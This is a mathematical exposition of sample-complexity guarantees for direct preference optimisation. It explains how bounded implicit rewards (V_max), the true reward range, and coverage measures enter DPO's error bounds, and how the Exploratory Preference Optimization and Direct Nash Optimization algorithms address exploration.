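# Bounded implicit rewards in the theory of direct preference optimisation

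## Implicit rewards and sample guarantees

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the judgements and then train the language model to score well under it. DPO replaces the separate reward model with an implicit reward, a quantity computed from the language model's own probabilities.

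Theorists have since proved that DPO-style methods find a good model from a finite number of judgements. The proofs usually assume that the implicit reward has a bounded range, written V_max, and their error bounds grow with V_max. How useful such a proof is for a real model therefore depends on whether V_max is finite and, if so, how large it is.

### Preferences as differences in reward

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Theorists therefore treat the model as a policy π, a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to each prompt x. Training starts from a fixed reference policy π_ref, typically a model already fine-tuned on example answers. In the standard set-up, π_ref generates two responses to a prompt and an annotator picks the better one. The training data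 consist of n such comparisons.

The step from choices to rewards rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a reward r(x,y), which nobody observes directly, and that an annotator prefers y to y' with probability

σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any real number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 means an even split, 1 means a 73% preference, 2.9 means 95%, and 6.9 means 99.9%. No finite difference gives 100%. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change any predicted preference, because the predictions depend only on reward differences.

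The model makes strong assumptions about people's preferences. It rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges when adopting it. It also implies that odds multiply. If annotators favour A over B by 19 to 1 (95%) and B over C by 19 to 1, they must favour A over C by 361 to 1 (99.7%). Modest preferences between responses ranked next to each other can thus add up to a wide range of rewards from the best response to the worst.

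### From a penalised objective to the DPO loss

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses y drawn from π. The positive number β sets the strength of this KL regularisation, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

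DPO begins from the fact that this problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the two terms of the objective combine into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β),

where

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), and Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is π = π_β. This policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute the scaling factor Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response.

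Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the reward of a second response to the same prompt and it cancels, which leaves a reward difference made of nothing but four probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. DPO puts the trainable policy π where π_β stood, takes the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's actual choice of y over y', and minimises its negative logarithm:

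loss = −log σ( β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) ).

This is ordinary logistic loss, averaged over the comparisons. The expression inside σ is the implicit reward gap, and β times a response's log ratio is its implicit reward, up to the omitted term that depends only on the prompt. The name applies to any policy, trained or not, that gives every response some probability, because each such policy is the exact optimum of the regularised problem for its own implicit reward. Training has to make this reward agree with the annotators'.

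To show the size of these quantities, this example uses invented probabilities for a prompt with short answers. It sets β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' paper.

| Response | π_ref | π | Log ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, y | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| Rejected, y' | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.61 | −0.161 |

The implicit reward gap is 0.230, so σ(0.230) is 0.557 and the loss is 0.585. Before training, π equalled π_ref, so the gap was 0 and the loss was 0.693. The policy initially favoured the rejected answer by 5 to 2 and now favours the preferred one by 4 to 1, but the implicit reward gap still corresponds to a preference of only 56%.

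Matching annotators who prefer y 95% of the time requires an implicit reward gap of 2.9. At β = 0.1, the two log ratios must then differ by 29, which changes the relative probability by a factor of about 4 trillion. Even if the preferred answer's probability rises from 0.02 to 1, a fifty-fold increase, the rejected answer's probability must fall by a factor of nearly 80 billion. The change per token is less extreme for long responses. Over two responses of 200 tokens each, a difference of 29 averages 0.145 per position, or a shift of about 16% in the relative probability of the tokens there.

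### What a sample guarantee promises

With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss would recover π_β. A sample guarantee is a theorem about the case of n comparisons. It fixes in advance a policy class Π, the set of policies from which training may choose, such as all the settings of one network's weights. In its usual form it says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy falls short of a comparison policy by at most

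A · √( log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class and A collects everything else. The proofs assume a finite class for simplicity, and standard arguments extend them to infinite classes. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measures the shortfall in expected reward alone, while *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) measures it in reward minus the KL penalty.

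Solving the formula for n gives the sample complexity, the number of comparisons that suffices for a given error. If Π holds a million policies, δ is 1%, the tolerable error is 0.1 and A is 1, then log(|Π|/δ) is 18.4 and about 1,840 comparisons suffice. Squaring the size of the class, to a trillion policies, raises the number only to about 3,220. With the original million policies, raising A from 1 to 10 raises it to about 184,000, because n grows with the square of A. V_max is one of the quantities in A, so a range ten times as wide can require a hundred times as many comparisons.

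No such theorem holds for an arbitrary policy class Π. The usual requirement is realizability, meaning that Π contains the optimal regularised policy π_β. Because a policy and its implicit reward determine each other up to the prompt-only term, realizability can also be stated as a condition on the reward. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) does this in its analysis of DPO by assuming that the true reward lies in a bounded class of implicit rewards induced by Π. This assumption includes both realizability and a bound on the rewards' range.

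Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, list many theoretical papers that assume realizability, but they argue that it often fails in practice. A DPO policy generates token by token, so at each token it has to encode how every possible continuation would affect the final reward, along with the reference policy's probabilities. A separate reward model only has to score finished responses. They prove that when the policy class lacks the optimal policy but a reward model can still represent the true reward, RLHF finds the best available policy, while DPO can settle on a worse one even with infinite data. When the reward model is weak and the policy class is sufficiently rich, DPO does better. Realizability is therefore a substantial assumption, and when it fails, it leaves an error that more comparisons cannot remove.

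### Coverage

Preference comparisons provide information only about the responses they contain. The standard measure of how well the data cover a policy π is its concentrability coefficient, C(π). This is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π, where π_ref is the reference policy. It equals 1 when π is the reference policy and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π_ref. Some analyses use the largest value of the ratio instead.

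If a prompt has only two possible responses and π_ref gives each half the time, the policy that always gives the first has C = 1/0.5 = 2, and nearly any dataset will contain many comparisons between the two. If π_ref instead gives the first response once in a thousand times, the same policy has C = 1,000. A dataset of 500 comparisons contains 1,000 sampled responses, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is the rare one. In that case every comparison is between two copies of the common response, so the implicit reward gap is zero for every policy and the DPO loss is the same for all of them. Training could then return the policy that always gives the rare response, regardless of that response's quality.

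The policy that always gives the common response, by contrast, has C = 1/0.999, barely above 1. A guarantee with single-policy concentrability depends only on the coefficient of the policy to be matched. In the example, a few comparisons would therefore be enough to guarantee a result about as good as always giving the common response. A guarantee with all-policy concentrability depends on the largest coefficient in the class, here 1,000, so it is weak even though the data cover the sensible target well. The difference matters for overoptimisation, the loss of true quality that occurs when a policy exploits errors in a learned reward. Huang and colleagues call single-policy concentrability the gold standard because the learned policy then does about as well as any policy the data cover adequately, and so never much worse than the reference. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference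 Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the same standard and reports that DPO does not meet it, since DPO depends on an all-policy coefficient.

DPO's guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy, and tighter proofs would not remove this dependence. Song and colleagues show that if the reference policy does not cover some policies in the class, DPO can guarantee nothing about the regularised objective. Their counterexample keeps the true reward bounded and does not rely on large errors in reward learning, which earlier counterexamples allowed. RLHF needs only a weaker condition, which concerns policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference.

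Collecting new responses during training does not necessarily help. Xie and colleagues study online DPO, in which the current policy generates new responses for annotators to compare after each round of training. They construct a two-response problem in which π_ref rarely generates the better response, and prove that for small β online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the optimum for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. They say the same argument applies to offline DPO.

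### The range of the preferences and the range of the models

These theorems use two ranges that are easy to confuse because both have the units of reward. One is R_max, the range of the true reward. Huang and colleagues assume that the true reward r lies between 0 and R_max, which under the Bradley–Terry model limits how strongly annotators can prefer one response to another. If R_max is 2.9, no response beats another more than 95% of the time. R_max depends on the annotators and the prompts, not on any trained model.

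The existence of a finite R_max is a mild assumption. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes in a proof that if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and there are finitely many prompts and responses, then the true reward is finite and has a maximum and a minimum. The argument gives no estimate of their size. It also fails if annotators are unanimous about even one pair, such as a correct sum and an incorrect one, because a deterministic preference requires an infinite reward difference.

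V_max is a limit on the models. Written for DPO, the assumption is that for every policy π in the class, every prompt x and every two responses y and y', the implicit reward gap

| β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) |

is at most V_max. Huang and colleagues bound the gap between two responses in this way, although for a modified implicit reward that goes with their chi-squared penalty. Xie and colleagues bound each log ratio separately, by V_max/β in either direction, which allows a gap of up to 2V_max.

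The optimal policy's implicit reward gaps equal the true ones, so realizability requires the policy class Π to allow gaps as wide as the widest true gap, which may be as large as R_max. Realizability sets no upper limit on the gaps. If one builds Π by taking reward functions with values between 0 and R_max and converting each into its optimal policy, every gap stays within R_max and the boundedness assumption holds by construction. Developers instead build language models by adjusting a network's weights, and a network that can represent π_β can also represent many other policies, including ones that don't match any preferences annotators could plausibly have.

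For those policies the log ratio has no general limit in either direction. It falls towards minus infinity as π(y|x) approaches zero. For a given response it can be at most −log π_ref(y|x), the value for a policy that always produces that response, but this maximum grows without bound as responses get longer and less probable. If the reference policy gives a 200-token response an average log probability of log(1/2) per token, a policy that has memorised the response has a log ratio of 139. At β = 0.1 its implicit reward is 13.9, nearly five times the reward difference that corresponds to a 95% preference. Both values would double for a response twice as long with the same average. Each network with finite weights may well have a finite range, but the theorems require a single bound that holds for the entire class.

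The KL penalty from which DPO is derived does not bound the implicit reward. The penalty is an average over responses sampled from the policy being trained, whereas DPO's loss uses only the responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues prove that when the data cover only some of the possible responses, a policy trained by an offline method such as DPO can end up with an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

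## Where the reward range enters the error bound

Neither the KL penalty nor the DPO loss keeps implicit rewards within a fixed range, so theorists assume one. The assumption takes two forms, which differ by at most a factor of two for DPO. The proofs show that maximum likelihood predicts annotators' preferences accurately, convert the predictions back into rewards, and extend the result to the policy that training returns. The range matters most in the conversion to rewards, where a crude argument makes the error bound exponential in V_max, while a more careful one makes it proportional to V_max and exponential only in R_max.

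### Two forms of the assumption

Xie and colleagues limit the size of each response's log ratio to V_max/β, which allows implicit reward gaps of up to 2V_max. Huang and colleagues limit the gaps themselves to V_max.

For DPO, the gap condition implies the log-ratio condition with the same V_max, because the probabilities under π and under π_ref both sum to one. The trained policy therefore cannot give every response more probability than the reference policy does, so some response has a ratio π/π_ref of at most 1 and an implicit reward of at most zero. Under the gap condition, no other response's implicit reward can exceed that reward by more than V_max, so no implicit reward is above V_max. Likewise, some response has a ratio of at least 1, so no implicit reward is below −V_max.

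The difference between two log ratios can be as much as twice the larger one in absolute value. Suppose that π_ref gives two responses probabilities of 1% and 99%, and that the trained policy swaps them. The log ratios are then 4.6 and −4.6, and they differ by 9.2, so the factor of two is reached. If the trained policy instead cuts the rare response from 1% to 0.01%, the log ratios are −4.6 and 0.01, and the difference is almost equal to the larger one in absolute value.

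Both conditions exclude any policy that gives zero probability to a response the reference policy can produce, since the log ratio for that response would be minus infinity. From here on, V_max denotes the limit on gaps.

### From comparisons to preference probabilities

Each policy in Π predicts, from its implicit reward gaps, how often annotators will prefer one response to another. Minimising the DPO loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation over |Π| preference models, and under realizability the true model is among them.

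The standard result for maximum likelihood measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, which for two distributions p and q is the sum of (√p − √q)² over the possible outcomes. A comparison has two outcomes, y wins or y' wins. Let D² be this distance between a policy's predictions and the true preferences, averaged over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from π_ref. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that DPO returns satisfies

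D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

To prove this, we fix a policy and, for each comparison, take the square root of the probability it assigned to the annotator's choice divided by the true probability of that choice. The average of this square root is 1 − D²/2. The comparisons are independent, so the product over all n of them has an average of (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, each policy's product exceeds |Π|/δ times its average with probability at most δ/|Π|. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the product is at most (|Π|/δ) · e^(−nD²/2) for every policy in the class at once. The maximum-likelihood policy fits the data at least as well as the true preference model, so its product is at least 1. Combining these two bounds and taking logarithms gives the result.

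Neither V_max nor R_max appears in the Hellinger distance bound. The Hellinger distance compares probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1, so a policy may predict a preference with 99.9999% probability or have implicit rewards in the thousands without weakening the bound.

The squared difference between two preference probabilities is at most their squared Hellinger distance, so the same bound applies to the squared error in the predicted probabilities. With a million policies, δ = 1% and 10,000 comparisons, the root-mean-square error in the predicted preferences is at most 6.1 percentage points.

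### From probabilities back to rewards

A policy's quality depends on rewards, which are hard to recover from probabilities because the logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends. Near an even split, where the curve is steep, an error of 1 percentage point in the probability corresponds to an error of about 0.04 in the reward gap. Near a 99% preference, the same error can be the difference between a gap of 4.6 and an infinite one.

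*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why error bounds grow exponentially with R_max. The reward error is roughly the probability error divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the true gap, and this slope is about e^(−R) when the gap R is large. The approximation is accurate when the learned gap is close to the true one. It does not cover policies whose implicit rewards are far outside the true range, which are the reason for assuming a V_max.

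An obvious way to cover every permitted reward gap is to use the sigmoid's smallest slope over that range. If learned gaps can reach V, that slope is about e^(−V), so the reward error is at most about e^V times the probability error. The error bound would then grow exponentially with V_max.

A better bound treats the true gap and the learned gap separately. Let the true gap z lie in [−R, R] and the learned gap z' in [−V, V], with V ≥ R ≥ 1. Then

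| z' − z | ≤ 5 · V · e^R · | σ(z') − σ(z) |.

Suppose the learned gap is at most R + 1 in size, so it is inside the true range or only just outside. The difference between σ(z) and σ(z') equals the distance between z and z' multiplied by the slope of σ at some point between them. The slope in this region is smallest at R + 1, where it is at least 0.28 · e^(−R). The gap error is therefore at most 3.6 · e^R times the probability error, which is within the claimed bound because V is at least 1.

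Now suppose the learned gap is larger than R + 1. The true gap is at most R, so the probability error is at least σ(R + 1) − σ(R). For R = 1 this is 0.881 − 0.731 = 0.150, and for every R ≥ 1 it is at least 0.40 · e^(−R). The gap error is at most V + R, which is at most 2V, so it is at most 2V / (0.40 · e^(−R)) = 5 · V · e^R times the probability error. The case of learned gaps below −(R + 1) follows by symmetry, which completes the proof.

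If the true gap is 2 and the learned gap is 10, the preference probabilities are 0.881 and 0.99995. The gap error of 8 is then about 67 times the probability error of 0.119. The inequality allows a ratio of up to 369, whereas the smallest-slope argument allows about 22,000. Chen and colleagues' approximation, which uses the slope at the true gap, would give 9.5, which is too low because the learned gap is far from the true one.

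The table gives the ratio of gap error to probability error for other combinations, with the smallest-slope bound in the last row.

| True gap | Learned gap 10 | Learned gap 20 | Learned gap 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 151 | 319 |
| 4 | 334 | 890 | 2,002 |
| 6 | 1,648 | 5,662 | 13,751 |
| Smallest-slope bound | 22,000 | 485 million | 2.4 × 10^17 |

Doubling the learned gap from 20 to 40 slightly more than doubles the ratio, whereas adding 2 to the true gap multiplies it by about six or seven when the learned gap is 20 or more. A learned gap of 20 is almost indistinguishable from one of 40 because the curve is flat there, but the data can still show that both are too large. Once a learned gap leaves the true range, the probability error has a minimum size that depends only on R, and moving the gap further out increases the reward error only in proportion to the distance moved.

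Only the constant in the inequality can be improved. Suppose the true gap is R and the learned gap is V, with V at least 2R. The gap error is then at least V/2 and the probability error is below e^(−R), so the ratio of gap error to probability error is above ½ · V · e^R, which is one tenth of the upper bound.

### From the data to the trained policy

The bounds so far are averages over pairs of responses drawn from π_ref, but the trained policy may favour responses that are rare under π_ref. To connect the two, write r for the true reward and r̂ for the implicit reward of the trained policy π. As the derivation of DPO showed, π is the exact optimum of the regularised problem for r̂. The optimal policy π_β therefore cannot beat π when r̂ supplies the rewards, and if it does better under r, the difference must come from errors in r̂. In symbols, the shortfall of π in reward minus the KL penalty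 is at most

E[r − r̂ under π_β] + E[r̂ − r under π].

Subtracting the average of r − r̂ under π_ref from the left-hand term and adding it to the right-hand term leaves the sum unchanged. Each term then becomes the average error in the reward gap between a response from π_β or π and a response from π_ref. This removes the part of the implicit reward that depends only on the prompt, a part that cannot be learned from comparisons.

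Moving such an average onto the data distribution means weighting each response by π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The average of the squared weight under π_ref is the concentrability coefficient C(π). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average gap error under π ≤ √( C(π) · average squared gap error under π_ref ),

and the same holds for π_β. Nobody knows before training which policy DPO will return, so the guarantee has to use C_max, the largest coefficient in the class. Setting R = R_max and V = V_max in the conversion and combining the bounds gives

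shortfall ≤ 15 · V_max · e^(R_max) · √( C_max · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, state a DPO bound of the same form, also with all-policy concentrability, but with R_max in place of V_max. That substitution is natural when every implicit reward gap stays within R_max, a restriction they impose on the policy class in their own theorems. Their exponential factor is larger, at e^(4R_max) inside the square root, or e^(2R_max) outside it.

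### Which powers the published proofs support

Viano and colleagues take the factor e^(2R_max) from Huang and colleagues, whose main theorem has an error proportional to V_max · e^(2R_max)/√n. Huang and colleagues' proof sketch gives smaller powers of V_max and e^(R_max). It bounds the average squared gap error by a multiple of V_max · e^(2R_max)/n, whose square root is √V_max · e^(R_max)/√n. With these powers, doubling V_max would require only twice as much data to keep the same error bound.

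The full proof in Huang and colleagues' appendix supports the theorem, so the powers in the sketch appear to be a slip. During training, they clip each implicit reward gap to the interval from −2R_max to 2R_max, replacing any value outside it with the nearer endpoint. No learned gap is therefore larger than 2R_max when probabilities are converted to rewards. The conversion gives an average squared error of at most 128 · R_max² · e^(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ)/n, which does not contain V_max.

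V_max enters when the proof removes the clipping, a necessary step because the trained policy is optimal for its unclipped implicit reward. True gaps never exceed R_max, so a learned gap can exceed 2R_max only where the clipped gap is already wrong by at least R_max. If the average squared clipped error is ε², Markov's inequality limits the share of such pairs in the data to ε²/R_max². Each pair adds an error of at most V_max. Bounding the error under another policy π takes the square root of this share and gives V_max · √C(π) · ε/R_max. Since ε is proportional to R_max · e^(2R_max), the R_max outside the exponent cancels, leaving a factor of V_max · e^(2R_max). Xie and colleagues' guarantee for an online variant of DPO has the factor (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max), which is of the same order when V_max is at least R_max.

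The exponent containing R_max is larger than necessary. Huang and colleagues' conversion lemma has e^(2R) where the two-case argument gives e^R. Their printed proof also uses an incorrect derivative of the logistic function, but the lemma is still true because the two-case argument proves a stronger inequality under the same conditions.

Bounding the reward error directly from Hellinger distance, rather than through differences in probability, improves the bound further. Hellinger distance compares square roots, which makes it more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If the true gap is 6.9 and the learned gap is 10, the less favoured response wins 0.1% of the time in truth and 0.0045% according to the policy. The probabilities differ by about 0.001, while the Hellinger distance is about 0.025. For a large gap R, the less favoured response's probability is about e^(−R), and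 its square root is about e^(−R/2). Repeating the two cases with Hellinger distance gives a gap error of at most 15 · V · e^(R/2) times that distance.

Viano and colleagues prove a bound with the same exponent for a loss that adds numerical ratings of the responses to the comparisons. When the ratings are too noisy to help, the bound has R_max² · e^(R_max) under a square root, which gives a factor of R_max · e^(R_max/2). As the assumed noise grows without limit, the rating term vanishes and only the DPO loss remains. This suggests a better rate for DPO, on the restricted policy class, than the one they quote for it.

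### The cost in comparisons

When the error is proportional to V_max · e^(2R_max)/√n, the number of comparisons n must grow in proportion to V_max² · e^(4R_max) to keep the error fixed. Doubling V_max then requires 4 times as many comparisons. Raising R_max by 1 requires e^4, or about 55, times as many, the same increase as multiplying V_max by 7.4.

With the sharper exponents, a wide true reward range requires fewer comparisons, but the number still grows exponentially with the range. The table shows how many times more comparisons each version of the bound requires when V_max is fixed. The right-hand column corresponds to raising the strongest preference from about 95% to 99.9%.

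| Factor in the error bound | R_max rises by 1 | R_max rises from 2.9 to 6.9 |
|---|---|---|
| e^(2R_max), as published | 55 | 8.9 million |
| e^(R_max), from the two cases | 7.4 | 3,000 |
| e^(R_max/2), from Hellinger distance | 2.7 | 55 |

Xie and colleagues regard exponential dependence on R_max as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, but Chen and colleagues have since avoided it in the online setting by changing which responses annotators compare. Chen and colleagues consider large values of R_max common in practice, because annotators' preferences are nearly unanimous when a question has a single correct answer.

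These formulas are more useful for comparing data requirements than for planning a dataset. With the constant 15, a million policies, δ = 1%, C_max = 2 and R_max = 2.9, the DPO bound requires about 27 billion comparisons to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 when V_max = 10, and about 110 billion when V_max = 20. The proof assumes the worst case at every stage, so training may need far fewer.

The fourfold increase from doubling V_max also assumes that C_max stays the same. The assumption on log ratios by itself allows a policy to make a response up to e^(V_max/β) times as likely as it is under π_ref, and C_max can be equally large. At β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000 for V_max = 1 and 485 million for V_max = 2. Without more information about how well the data cover the policy class, DPO's guarantee is therefore exponential in V_max through the concentrability coefficient. A developer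 cannot simply choose a class with a small coefficient, because realizability requires the class to contain π_β, which can make a response up to e^(R_max/β) times as likely as the reference policy does.

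## Exploratory Preference Optimization

DPO's guarantee is weak when the reference policy rarely produces the responses that a good policy would give. Collecting new comparisons during training can help, but only if they include responses that the old ones lacked. Xie and colleagues designed Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), an online variant of DPO, to seek out such responses. Their error bound replaces worst-case coverage by π_ref with coverability, which can be far smaller, but the bound still contains V_max. They cite a paper from a month earlier, co-written by Xie, Rosset and Awadallah, for the assumption behind V_max.

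### The condition in Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) drops the Bradley–Terry model to allow circular preferences. It looks instead for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the annotator's preference.

In each round t, their algorithm defines the reward of a response as its average win rate against responses from the current policy π_t. It then fits a new policy π with a logistic loss like DPO's, so that η log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) matches this reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The constant η and the policy π_t replace DPO's β and π_ref.

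The boundedness condition covers every policy π in Π, every policy π_t that the algorithm could reach in round t, and every prompt and response:

−B ≤ log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) ≤ B.

Rosset and colleagues call this bound R_max, although it limits the policies and not the true reward. It corresponds to V_max/β, and the letter B avoids confusion here. Their theorem concerns the total variation distance between the learned policy and the exact target of the round, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With N comparisons, the average squared distance is at most a constant times

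C_t · B² · log(|Π|/δ) / N,

where C_t measures how well the data cover the learned policy and the target. Doubling B therefore requires four times as many comparisons, the same price that V_max carries in the DPO bounds.

The proof uses B when it converts probabilities into rewards. The true reward is a win rate, so no true reward gap exceeds 1, and the proof bounds the gap error by (1 + e) · ηB, or about 3.7 · ηB, times the probability error. The exponential factor remains, but it is a small constant because the reward range is 1. Rosset and colleagues suggest multiplying the rewards and η by a constant c in their practical version, which treats the winner of each comparison as certain to win. The factor 1 + e then grows to 1 + e^c, which is 149 at c = 5. They acknowledge that a larger η worsens the sample complexity, and they train only on pairs with a clear winner so that η does not have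 to be too large.

B can be very large. The theoretical algorithm starts from a uniform distribution over all responses, and the condition applies in the first round too. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 200 tokens, any policy that gives one response a probability of one half has a log ratio of about 2,074 for that response. The practical version starts from π_ref, which allows a smaller B. Rosset and colleagues concede that the assumption is unconventional but call the log ratio "directly measurable and controllable in practice", and Xie and colleagues say the same of V_max.

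### Online rounds with an optimism term

XPO starts with π_ref as its current policy π_1. Round t has three steps:

1. Draw a prompt x_t, a response y_t from the current policy π_t, and a response y'_t from π_ref.
2. Ask an annotator which response is better, and add the comparison to the dataset.
3. Choose as π_(t+1) the policy in Π that minimises α · Σ log π(y'_i|x_i) + Σ (DPO loss on comparison i), where both sums run over all rounds so far.

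After T rounds, the algorithm returns whichever of its policies does best on the regularised objective, which a developer can estimate with validation data.

The first sum is the optimism term, weighted by α ≥ 0. Without this term, XPO would differ from online DPO only in its sampling, since online DPO draws both responses from the current policy. If the current policy nearly always gives the same answer, two draws from it are usually identical and the comparison is useless. Xie and colleagues report that for small β this can prevent adequate exploration even when π_ref has good coverage.

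Minimising the optimism term lowers the probability of responses that π_ref has already produced, which leaves more probability for others. Its connection with reward comes from the derivation of DPO. Every policy π is optimal for its own implicit reward r̂, so

β log(π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) = r̂(x,y') − β log Ẑ(x),

where β log Ẑ(x) is the highest value of the regularised objective that any policy could reach on this prompt if r̂ were the true reward. Comparisons leave a constant in r̂ undetermined for each prompt. Choose it so that r̂ and the true reward have the same average over responses from π_ref. The average of the left-hand side over those responses is then a fixed number minus β log Ẑ(x), so lowering it means raising β log Ẑ(x). Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, the optimism term thus favours the one whose implicit reward implies the highest attainable value.

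Reinforcement learning theorists call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. The new policy earns a high reward if the high estimate is right, and otherwise the next comparisons between the policy's responses and those of π_ref provide evidence against the estimate. Xie and colleagues also mention a concurrent method that reverses the sign of the term, which makes offline training pessimistic about unfamiliar responses.

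### The two-response problem

Online DPO lacks this term, and its lower bound is proved with an example that shows the effect. The example has two responses, with rewards 1 and ½, so annotators prefer the better one 62% of the time. The reference policy gives the better response with probability e^(−1/(8β)), which is 3.7 in a million at β = 0.01. The policy class contains only π_ref and the optimal policy π_β, which at this β gives the better response almost every time.

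Online DPO starts at π_ref and draws two copies of the common response in nearly every round. These comparisons cannot distinguish the two policies, and the proof assumes that online DPO then keeps π_ref. With probability about 37%, the better response does not appear in the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds, and during those rounds the policy falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8, and by 3/8 at β = 0.01.

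The result depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. An algorithm that chose at random between the two policies would soon pick π_β. Keeping π_ref is still realistic for gradient-based training, because the loss on two identical responses is constant, and its zero gradient leaves the network unchanged.

The bound is also very sensitive to β. The number of rounds falls from 134,000 at β = 0.01 to 259 at β = 0.02 and about 6 at β = 0.05. The original DPO paper's default of 0.1 lies outside the range for which Xie and colleagues state the result, so the example illustrates a problem with weak regularisation.

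XPO succeeds almost at once on the same problem. After a first comparison between two copies of the common response, π_ref and π_β have equal DPO losses, but the log probability of that response is close to 0 under π_ref and −37.5 under π_β. XPO therefore selects π_β for the second round for any positive α.

If α is too large, XPO can keep choosing a policy that wrongly favours a rare, bad response. Suppose the rare response has reward 0 instead of 1, and the class contains the correct policy and one that wrongly favours the rare response by 0.5. While the wrong policy is in use, each comparison raises its loss by an average of 0.12 relative to the correct policy, but the optimism term lowers its total by 37.5α per round. If α is above about 0.0033, the optimism term outweighs the added loss on average, so XPO keeps choosing the wrong policy.

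### The assumption and the theorem

XPO's guarantee assumes realizability and, for every policy in Π, every prompt and every response, the log-ratio condition

| log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) | ≤ V_max/β.

Compared with the condition in *Direct Nash Optimization*, the fixed reference policy replaces the current one, and the factor β expresses the bound in units of reward. Under these assumptions, and with a suitable α, Xie and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the returned policy falls short of π_β on the regularised objective by at most a constant times

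(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²(T) / T ).

The factor (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) comes mainly from converting preference probabilities into rewards. C_cov is the coverability of the policy class, and log|Π| is the usual dependence on the number of policies in it. T is the number of rounds and also the number of comparisons, since each round adds one comparison.

The bound has no factor of e^(1/β), so a developer can shrink β as T grows. This makes the KL penalty negligible and turns the result into a guarantee about reward alone. It works only if V_max and C_cov stay moderate as β falls.

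V_max also affects the algorithm itself, because the theorem sets α to a constant times

β / ((V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max)) · √( log(|Π|T/δ) / (T · C_cov) ).

A developer following the theorem would need values for V_max, R_max and C_cov before training. In the offline analysis of DPO, V_max appears only in the error bound, and its value does not change the training procedure.

The theorem also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. The optimism term makes the loss non-convex even for simple policy classes, so training may stop at a poor local solution. Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder as β approaches zero, where exploration matters most.

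### How much coverage the assumption provides

A bound on every log ratio is a strong condition, and one might suspect that it already solves the coverage problem. Xie and colleagues argue that it does not, and coverability makes the comparison precise. It is the smallest number C for which some distribution μ satisfies

π(y|x) ≤ C · μ(y|x) for every policy π in Π and every prompt and response.

μ can be any distribution, and the algorithm does not need it as an input. For a single prompt, coverability equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in Π assigns to each response. Setting μ proportional to those highest probabilities achieves this value, and no μ gives a smaller one because its probabilities must sum to one.

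Taking μ = π_ref and applying the assumption gives C_cov ≤ e^(V_max/β). In the two-response problem at β = 0.01, the largest absolute log ratio is 37.5, so V_max is only 0.375. The table compares three measures of coverage for that problem.

| Measure of coverage | Value |
|---|---|
| Bound from the assumption, e^(V_max/β) | 1.9 × 10^16 |
| Largest actual value of π/π_ref | 268,000 |
| Coverability, C_cov | 2 |

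The required number of rounds is roughly proportional to the measure in the bound, so replacing the largest value of π/π_ref with coverability reduces the number of rounds by a factor of about 134,000 in this example. The example also supports the claim that the problem remains difficult under the assumption, since online DPO can fail for 134,000 rounds even though V_max is below 1.

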